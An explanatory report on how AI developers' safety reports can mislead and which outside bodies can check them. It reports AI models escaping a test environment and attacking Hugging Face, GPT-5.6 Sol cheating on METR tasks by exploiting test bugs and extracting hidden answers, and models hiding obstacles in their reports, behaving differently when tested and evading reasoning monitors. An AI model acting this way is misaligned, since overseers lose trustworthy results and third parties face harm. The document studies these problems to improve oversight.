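# Independent Bodies and AI Safety Reporting: Powers, Limits and Accountability

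## What is AI safety reporting, and who can intervene in it?

In AI safety reporting, the companies that train AI models (developers) test them for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, then publish the results. Developers do this mainly for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability. Laws often define these models by the amount of computing power used to train them. The developer chooses and runs most of the tests and writes the report. Outside bodies can question, check or contradict the report and, in a few cases, compel a change. Any of these acts, from a question to a fine or a halt, is an intervention.

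### From internal tests to a published report

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT) released on 17 November 2026, followed the usual course, starting with in-house testing. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes two standard methods at the large developers. Evaluators give the model harmful or misleading requests and check whether it refuses, and "red teams" try to bypass its safeguards with role-play, misleading instructions and repeated questioning. Developers do this during training as well as before launch, so that they can still fix what they find, and much of this work stays inside the company.

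OpenAI then compares the results with its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules it wrote for itself. The framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). It sets thresholds called High and Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, explains that a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, with suitable tools and access, it can discover unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-defended systems, with nobody directing each step.

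Outside testers usually get involved late. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the most consequential finding concerned an early variant in which OpenAI had switched off the classifiers, separate software that screens for dangerous biology. Without them, the model rarely refused requests on SecureBio's screening-evasion benchmark. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had always refused, so the weakness was in a backup safeguard that ordinary users would probably not have reached.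 Even so, SecureBio found the weakness and OpenAI fixed it before launch, which is about as well as the voluntary system can work.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day it released the model. A system card is the technical report that accompanies a new model. This one has chapters on training data, OpenAI's internal use of the model, each tracked category of ability, threat modelling and safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its main judgements: Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and High for AI self-improvement, a first for a model that OpenAI has released externally. He also quotes findings that, compared with GPT-6 Astra, the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors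 that read its written reasoning.

A developer can revise a card after publishing it. Nineteen days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a benchmark for health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. It noted the revision in a change log. Anyone who had already copied the old scores would have had to check again to find the correction.

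*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) names users, policymakers, investors and insurers as the groups that need reliable ways to verify a developer's safety claims. Many customers presumably never open a system card and see the results on a launch page instead. OpenAI told buyers on its *GPT-6 Astra* page that they could delegate tasks "with greater confidence", and supported this with a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, did so in 48%. OpenAI built the test itself after agents running on its experimental models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

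Legislators also base policy on the reports, so poor disclosures will lead to poor policy. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as a way to generate evidence for later policy. In this account, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies get powers to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

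### What the terms mean

An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. Frazier, Jones and Patja (2024), in *Elliot Jones on the Importance and Current Limitations of AI Testing*, give the example of a history exam that asks every model the same hundreds of questions with known answers. An evaluation can also be as loose as giving an expert ten hours with the system to see what happens.

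Two things outside the model affect its score. The harness is the software around the model during a test, including its tools, memory, prompts and budget. Elicitation is the testers' effort to draw out the model's full ability. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute before February 2025, lists prompt design, extra training, added software and attempts to break safeguards among the institute's elicitation methods. The institute acknowledged that its efforts fell far short of what a motivated attacker might achieve. A low score on a dangerous ability may therefore only mean that testers did too little to elicit it.

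A safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a developer's published set of rules for which risks it tests for, what thresholds it uses, and what happens when a model crosses one. A safety report is any document in which a developer states test results or risk judgements about a model. This includes system cards, model reports, transparency reports, and launch pages that quote a safety test.

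"Audit" is the term people use most loosely. Jones found that some practitioners treat audits as a subset of evaluations, others treat evaluations as a subset of audits, and some use the words interchangeably. In the stricter sense, an audit is an outside party's check of a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria, using non-public information. It covers how the company makes decisions and secures its systems, as well as the model itself. By that standard, SecureBio carried out a useful evaluation with privileged access, but it was well short of an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit gives. They place the best current practice at level 1. They consider level 4, at which an auditor could rule out material deception by the company, infeasible for now.

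### Five kinds of outside body

Regulators administer rules written for AI. The European Union's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, is the leading example.

Law-enforcement authorities mostly apply older, general laws, such as bans on deceptive business practices. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it had strict control over its experiments while it missed or ignored signs that agents had got out. No court has ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging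 Face Hack* (2026).

State test institutes employ scientists to test models. Britain's AI Security Institute works with developers before release and also tests models already on the market. It has said that the science is too young for its tests to certify a model as safe.

Licensed private auditors are mostly a plan so far. Under this plan, a government designates private bodies, often called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to assess AI risks and safeguards. California's auditor laws take this approach. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still calling for an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" to police it. The nearest working example is the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff are to work inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with access like an employee's. Accenture does this by arrangement with Anthropic rather than under a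 state licence.

The remaining kind consists of non-profit evaluators and benchmark maintainers. These include METR, which measures how long and complex a task AI systems can complete on their own, and SecureBio. They also include the ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark whose score OpenAI put on its GPT-6 Astra launch page. Unlike other non-profits, a maintainer can correct or retire the benchmark itself.

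### A scale of seven powers

Outside bodies differ most in what they can do to a developer unwilling to cooperate. From weakest to strongest, their powers are asking questions, obtaining documents, running tests, publishing a contrary finding, ordering a correction, imposing a penalty and ordering a halt.

Anyone can ask an AI company about safety, but even the assessors it invites can have trouble getting answers. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company offered them model versions, source code, training data and talks with its researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers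 worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to speak to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to talk to other staff and that no standards for such arrangements exist yet. Both points may be fair, but OpenAI still controls the access.

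The recipient of a subpoena has a legal duty to respond, but that doesn't guarantee a full response. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened his investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena the same month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. He complains that he received little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

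Outside bodies can test a model without the developer's help once it is on sale, but testing it before release or with its safeguards switched off requires the developer's consent or a legal power. Consent usually comes with a deadline. SecureBio had four working days to test GPT-6 Astra, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), although a standard that several evaluators have adopted notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. Publishing a contrary finding does some damage to the developer's reputation but doesn't oblige it to act. Voluntary corrections, like OpenAI's to its HealthBench scores, are weak because the developer decides whether to make them, whereas an order removes that choice.

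The strongest interventions are penalties and halts. A halt stops a developer from releasing, selling or running a model. Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, reports that California is seeking a penalty of $2,500 per violation. That sum matters to a company of OpenAI's size only if the court counts a great many violations. The state also wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make it give up profits from the practices named in the suit.

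In the table, "by consent" means the developer can refuse, and "via court" means a judge must agree. The regulator column describes the EU's AI Office, and the law-enforcement column describes California's attorney general.

| Power | Regulators | Law enforcement | State test institutes | Licensed auditors | Non-profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obtain documents | Yes | By subpoena | By consent | By consent | By consent |
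| Test before release | Yes | No | By consent | By consent | By consent |
| Publish a contrary finding | Yes, within secrecy rules | In court filings | Yes, within agreed terms | Within agreed terms | Yes, within agreed terms |
| Order a correction | Yes | Via court | No | No | No |
| Penalise | Yes | Via court | No | No | No |
| Halt | Yes | Via court | No | No | No |

The bodies that do most of the outside testing hold none of the bottom three powers. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology and once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta, thinks this is the central problem. Outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", she says in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). SecureBio's experience with GPT-6.2 Astra is a partial counterexample,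 since OpenAI did change the model. But the fix was easy and OpenAI had good reason to make it, so the case is weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a finding that would delay a launch.

### Independent of whom?

Nearly every outside body calls itself independent, but the word can mean three different things. A body is independent of the developer if the company cannot reward or punish it for its findings through money, future business or access. It is independent of the government of the day if ministers cannot redirect it or silence it when its findings are awkward. It is independent of its funder if the funder has no say over what it examines or publishes.

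Britain's AI Security Institute is commercially independent of AI developers but not independent of government. It sells nothing to developers and has no financial stake in their models, and it cites the absence of conflicts of interest as a main reason to have third-party evaluators. But it is part of a government department, and the government of the day funds it and sets its mission. In February 2025 it changed its name from the AI Safety Institute. The name change isn't evidence about any test result, but a body inside a ministry has little protection if the government wants it to examine different or fewer risks. Its independence from developers is also limited, because it needs their consent to access a model before release.

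Private evaluators can have ties to the AI companies they assess. Accenture already had a separate deal to promote Anthropic's products to businesses when it agreed to evaluate the company's safety work. METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but NPR reports that it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a good deal of money into AI safety.

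People also move between AI developers and the bodies that check on them. One person who worked on *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California should check on developers, has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third has joined the California Office of Emergency Services. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and standard contract terms that would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

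## How can a safety report mislead?

A safety report can mislead even when nobody has a conflict of interest and every number in it is correct. A statement is false if it doesn't match what happened, as with the HealthBench scores that OpenAI took from misconfigured runs. It is misleading if it is accurate but leads a reasonable reader to a wrong belief, usually because the writer left out a condition of the test. It is uncertain if the evidence fits several answers, and a developer that says so isn't misleading anyone. Bans on deceptive practices generally cover misleading statements as well as false ones. None of these categories depends on intent, but Brundage and colleagues distinguish errors from fraud, which auditors find much harder to detect.

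### Selective reporting

A developer can run many tests, or one test many times, and publish only the results it likes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from earlier research. Some developers had published dangerous-ability results only for models with safeguards switched on, which understates how dangerous a model would be once somebody got round them. In ordinary performance tests, companies had tried several variants of a model to fit a particular benchmark, or compared their model with a competitor's outdated score. McCaslin and colleagues warn that the same could happen with safety tests.

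Leaving out a comparison can hide as much as leaving out a result. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind compared the model's chemistry and biology scores only with those of older Gemini models. A reader could see that the model had improved but not whether it was good enough to worry about. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added published scores for human experts. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (On one test the experts had sat a harder version, so that comparison flatters the model.)

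An auditor needs the full record of test runs, including abandoned ones, to detect selective reporting. Ideally, the auditor also has a test plan that the developer filed before testing began. The record should cover every model the company uses. Otherwise, an auditor may report favorably on the flagship product without examining a riskier internal model, an error that Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness.

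### Weak elicitation

Testers can miss a dangerous ability by making too little effort or by using a test format that is too easy. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. In the report on its o3 model, OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question. Both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress, probably because this version was too easy to show a difference between them. SecureBio later ran both models on the version it recommends, which requires the model to pick every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%.

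OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, so this was not concealment. But a reader of the o3 report had no reason to suspect that the model had become better at virology.

Exposing weak elicitation takes a detailed account of the prompts, tools, number of attempts and active safeguards, followed by a second team's attempt to beat the score. If a few days of extra work raise the score a lot, the first score was not an upper limit.

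### The choice of harness

In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled by how badly its GPT-5.6 Sol model did on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score tripled when OpenAI changed two settings in the harness and left the model as it was. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed long conversations so that the model could carry on working.

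The same thing happened on a larger scale with GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, much like the two settings from July. The table shows the score at each level of reasoning effort and the gain from changing the harness.

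| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from runs that differed in reasoning effort as well as harness, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the harness alone. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less at every level, about $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the other runs.

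Both figures are true. The Standard result shows how Astra compares with other companies' models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter result shows how well it does with software built for it. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread set Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. The outlet admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra's score was about eight times Sol's. The mismatched figures make it nearly thirteen times, which exaggerates an already large gain. OpenAI made the mistake easier to make, because the Japanese version of its launch text said Astra had topped out the benchmark at 99.9% in a sentence that didn't name the harness.

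An honest report of this result must state the harness and reasoning effort next to each score, show results from both harnesses at the same effort, and compare Sol's 7.8% only with Astra's Standard score. ARC Prize has promised to label both conditions from now on, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists the two harnesses. For other benchmarks, a checker would need the harness code and would have to rerun the models on a common harness.

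ARC-AGI-3 measures general ability rather than danger, so a developer may be tempted to quote the higher score on a launch page. On a test of hacking or weapons knowledge, a low score makes the model look safer. A developer could get a low score by testing the model with a bare harness, while attackers could build a better harness and get more out of the same model.

### The choice of scoring rule

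METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol produced three very different results from one set of runs. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It then estimates the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

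The difficulty was cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

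METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gives an estimate of over 270 hours, far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Discarding the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, but it also removes all the data from several of the longest and most informative tasks. The interval then runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

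The two extremes can reasonably be read as rough bounds on the model's honest ability. On each attempt where it cheated, the model would otherwise have either solved the task or failed, so counting all these attempts as failures gives the lower bound and counting them all as successes gives the upper. But the bounds differ by more than a factor of twenty, before allowing for sampling error. Treating cheating as mere failure is also a problem in a safety report, because finding a hole in a test environment is a skill that matters for security.

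METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based that judgement on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities.

An honest report has to include the three estimates, the intervals where they exist, the rule behind each estimate, and how often the model cheated. It also has to state that the safety conclusion rests on other evidence, some of it from the developer. "GPT-5.6 Sol has a time horizon of 11.3 hours" would be accurate but misleading on its own, as would the same sentence with 270 hours. METR's own post is a good example of how to report an uncertain result without misleading readers, and it discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text.

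A reader can't detect a convenient scoring rule from the final score. A checker needs transcripts of the individual runs to rescore them under a different rule. It also needs the prompts and task instructions, since METR believes their wording can affect how often a model cheats.

### A model that recognises the test

If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, its test results will overstate how safely it behaves elsewhere. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching or controlling them, NPR reported.

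Researchers at Transluce tested a version of this in August 2026 by keeping the tasks the same and changing who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. But when the user seemed to work for an AI lab, the models tended to answer more cautiously and produce longer, more critical reasoning. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person. Newer models do not, according to Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, which makes reading the reasoning, the most obvious check, less reliable.

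The Transluce experiment also points to a better check: running the same task with and without cues that suggest a test. A difference in behaviour is evidence that the cues mattered, even if the written reasoning never mentions them. In *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, Solozobov (2026) lists what an evaluation record should contain for this purpose: the cues present, any signs that the model noticed its situation or deliberately underperformed, and the reasoning that would let an analyst judge whether the cues mattered.

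Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample models when the models don't "think" anyone is looking. Steinhardt objects that sampling ordinary use doesn't let anyone anticipate a problem. He is right that such sampling comes too late to inform a decision about release, but it can still show whether the results from before release were accurate for ordinary use.

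METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. It took this as mildly reassuring, since a company that catches such behaviour would probably catch worse. METR adds that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade detection. A clean safety report could therefore mean either that a model is safer or that it is more evasive. METR thinks ordinary testing before release cannot determine which, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

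### A conclusion stronger than its result

In a sentence on the launch page, OpenAI compared Astra's 0% rate of exceeding its authorised target with GPT-5.6 Sol's 48%. That sentence doesn't give the number of trials or specify whether Astra, like Sol, ran without production safeguards.

The strength of a clean result depends on the number of trials. If a model never misbehaves in *n* independent trials, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That is about 10% after 30 clean trials and 0.3% after 1,000. Even 1,000 clean trials would be evidence only about situations like those in the test. A fall from 48% to zero is good evidence of improvement if the test conditions matched, but "you can delegate tasks with greater confidence" covers everything a customer might delegate.

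A safety report can mislead when its tests don't measure the risk in question. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, so even a perfect score would provide no evidence on those risks. Developers also run more targeted private tests, so the finding applies to these public benchmarks rather than to all safety reports.

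A safety report can also mislead readers if the product has changed since it was tested. Brundage and colleagues point out that a new tool, a looser filter or a change in how the company routes requests between models can alter a product's risk even if the underlying model stays the same.

A reader can check for overstatement by comparing the report's conclusion with a statement, written before the test, of which result would show that the danger was present or absent. Brundage and colleagues offer an example of careful wording, in which auditors who evaluated a system for three weeks through an API (the interface that outside software uses to send requests to a model) "found no evidence" that it could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A developer that shortened this to "cannot assist with cyberattacks" would be claiming more than a limited search can show.

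### What reporting standards ask for

STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. They drew it up in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The criteria fall into six groups:

- **Threat:** the danger that the test relates to, an example question, and the results that would rule a dangerous ability in or out.
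- **Test and grading:** the number and type of questions, and who or what graded the answers.
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the safeguards in force and the techniques used.
- **Performance:** average or best scores, the uncertainty and the number of runs.
- **Baseline:** human scores, or another comparison with an explanation.
- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what would falsify it, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreement.

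If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer should show it to an independent body and publish that body's confirmation. STREAM assesses only how well a test is reported, so a useless test would still do well if it were fully described.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria, including those for example questions, full details of elicitation and concrete conditions that would falsify the conclusions. OpenAI's best-documented test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind's. The reports predate STREAM, and all three scorers had helped to write it, though they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. The scorers also chose unusually detailed reports, so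 a typical one was presumably worse. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 reports.

*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a companion standard for external audits. Auditors would use it to document the audit's context rather than the model, and to state their justification, limitations and assumptions.

The largest 2026 study, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), covers benchmark results in general. It gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum output length. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the study had results from both the developer and an outside party. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers' contained 0.0%. The developers' figure may be too low, because some of the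 data came from automated conversion and copied leaderboards, which could have missed settings that developers had published.

Outside confirmation was also rare, as 98.2% of pairs were reported by only one party. Of 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, about half showed differences above the study's 5% threshold. Safety benchmarks did better in one respect, since only 0.8% of their results came from developers alone, compared with 15.1% for benchmarks of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence).

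Developers of AI agents often publish no safety results. Of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, 25 have developers who disclose no internal safety results, and 23 have no data from outside testing, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a broader scorecard, credits Anthropic with strong elicitation but recommends that it replace qualitative risk thresholds with numerical ones. Reed and colleagues made a similar complaint a year earlier about conclusions that no stated result could falsify. The index relies on public materials, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes, so its grades reflect what companies disclose and cannot confirm that the disclosures are true.

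### What access a checker needs

Even if a developer satisfied every reporting standard, readers would still have to take its word for the results. The EvalEval Coalition, which developed Evaluation Cards, advises policymakers to treat a company's safety score as "a claim, not an audited fact". Auditing that score requires access, and how much access depends on the claim.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how far each auditor could see into the model, how many queries it could make and how large the auditor itself was. They set three tasks:

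- **Measuring bias:** estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than a deeper view of the model.
- **Detecting manipulation:** spotting when a developer had passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Here access was decisive, and the model's early internal layers helped most.
- **Detecting lies:** judging whether a language model's reply was a lie. A first step into the internal layers brought most of the benefit. With kinds of lie the auditor hadn't trained on, deeper access didn't always help, but a larger auditor did.

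A company that refuses to open its model can sometimes compensate with more queries and computing power, but this works less well if the worry is that the company is doctoring the answers. The first two tasks used small purpose-built classifiers and only the third used large language models, so the effect sizes may not carry over to frontier models.

Technical access isn't enough either. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor given a million documents can get no more done than one given none. In his view, auditors "need access to people, primarily". Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors work in an environment where the developer cannot watch the tests, so that it can't train its next model to pass them. They also recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can.

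### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels, which tie the confidence an audit gives to the access the auditors have. Each level includes the access of the levels below it. The last column gives their estimates at the time.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Several model versions through an API, with safety filters on or off; written reasoning; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states about itself | Already |
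| AAL-2, moderate | Part of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; decision records; staff across departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving it | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | The full internals of all models; any process or decision; safety-related internal messages; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
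| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; facilities, at short notice | That nobody has a wholly new evasion method or an unknown way to break well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

For most of the faults described above, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. An AAL-1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests but can miss those that only sophisticated elicitation reveals. An AAL-2 auditor reruns a sample of the company's own evaluations, checks that the model it tested is the one on sale, and can catch cherry-picked results. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more. These are small sums for a frontier developer, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

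AAL-1 was the best practice in early 2026. METR's later test of GPT-5.6 Sol looks similar, since it relied on API access, the model's raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. Accenture may get deeper access at Anthropic, but its commercial tie to the company does not fit well with the stronger independence that AAL-2 calls for.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on tools that don't yet work well enough. To find a hidden training run, an auditor has to account for how a company used its computing power, which is technically hard to do reliably. Auditors also need secure environments where they can examine a valuable model without being able to leak it. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tested one such system, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use. AAL-4 would also require hardware that can produce proof of what it has run, and logging software with a mathematical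 proof that it works as intended.

The organisational demands are just as great. At AAL-3, a developer would have to let outsiders examine any of its decisions for years, someone else would have to pay those outsiders, and an oversight body would inspect the audit. The 2027 dates for both levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon after January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues marked both dates as uncertain even then.

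## Who can have an outdated benchmark replaced?

A developer can meet every reporting standard and still rely on a benchmark that no longer measures what readers think it does. So far, benchmarks have changed only when their owners corrected them or people stopped using them. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 lets an outsider demand a replacement for a particular benchmark, although one article of the AI Act gives the regulator a good argument for demanding one.

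### How a benchmark stops informing

SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, has had most of the faults a benchmark can have. It consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given each report with the unfixed code and writes a fix. Hidden automated tests then check whether the fix works and whether it breaks anything else. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark to produce the set, and GPT-4o solved 33.2% of it. OpenAI tracks coding progress under its Preparedness Framework, so errors in the benchmark can affect safety decisions.

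A benchmark is saturated when the leading models solve nearly every solvable task, so its score no longer distinguishes them. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score on the benchmark rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. Either the models had nearly stopped improving or many of the remaining tasks were faulty, and the score alone couldn't show which.

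Leaked answers raise scores without any gain in ability. The 12 projects are public, so developers train models on them. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized. All three produced details of some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the correct fix, including the line numbers, from a task's ID number alone.

Answers can also leak during the test itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the newer benchmark SWE-bench Pro after catching models copying solutions from the projects' change histories. The research organisation Epoch AI guards against this in its own runs of SWE-bench Verified by deleting the later history from each project and blocking network access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

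A faulty task can lower a score if its tests are so strict that they reject correct fixes, or raise it if they are so loose that they accept bad ones.

The last problem is that the task may not measure what the reader wants to know. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing who or what had written them. They approved only 68% of the human fixes, so METR scaled its results to allow for their inconsistency. On average, the models' benchmark scores were still about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' approval rate. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half the AI-written fixes that passed the automated tests.

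METR warns that the models got one attempt and no feedback, and the newest dates from 2025. Many of the rejections were for untidy code, which matters to a maintainer but wouldn't matter to an attacker. The same score could therefore overstate a model's usefulness to a software project but fairly reflect its usefulness to an attacker.

Safety testing can miss a subject entirely. For example, Prandi and colleagues found public benchmarks with no questions about evading human oversight. They also cite research on "safetywashing", which found that a model's general ability often explains high scores on safety benchmarks better than any safety feature.

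### The SWE-bench Verified audit, worked through

To find faulty tasks, OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on the benchmark and picked out 138 tasks that the model did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in at least 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a specific detail that a correct fix didn't need. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the task description.
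- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never requested. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, and its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

Since 59.4% of 138 is about 82, at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are known to be faulty. If nobody could solve any of the 82 without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be 83.6%.

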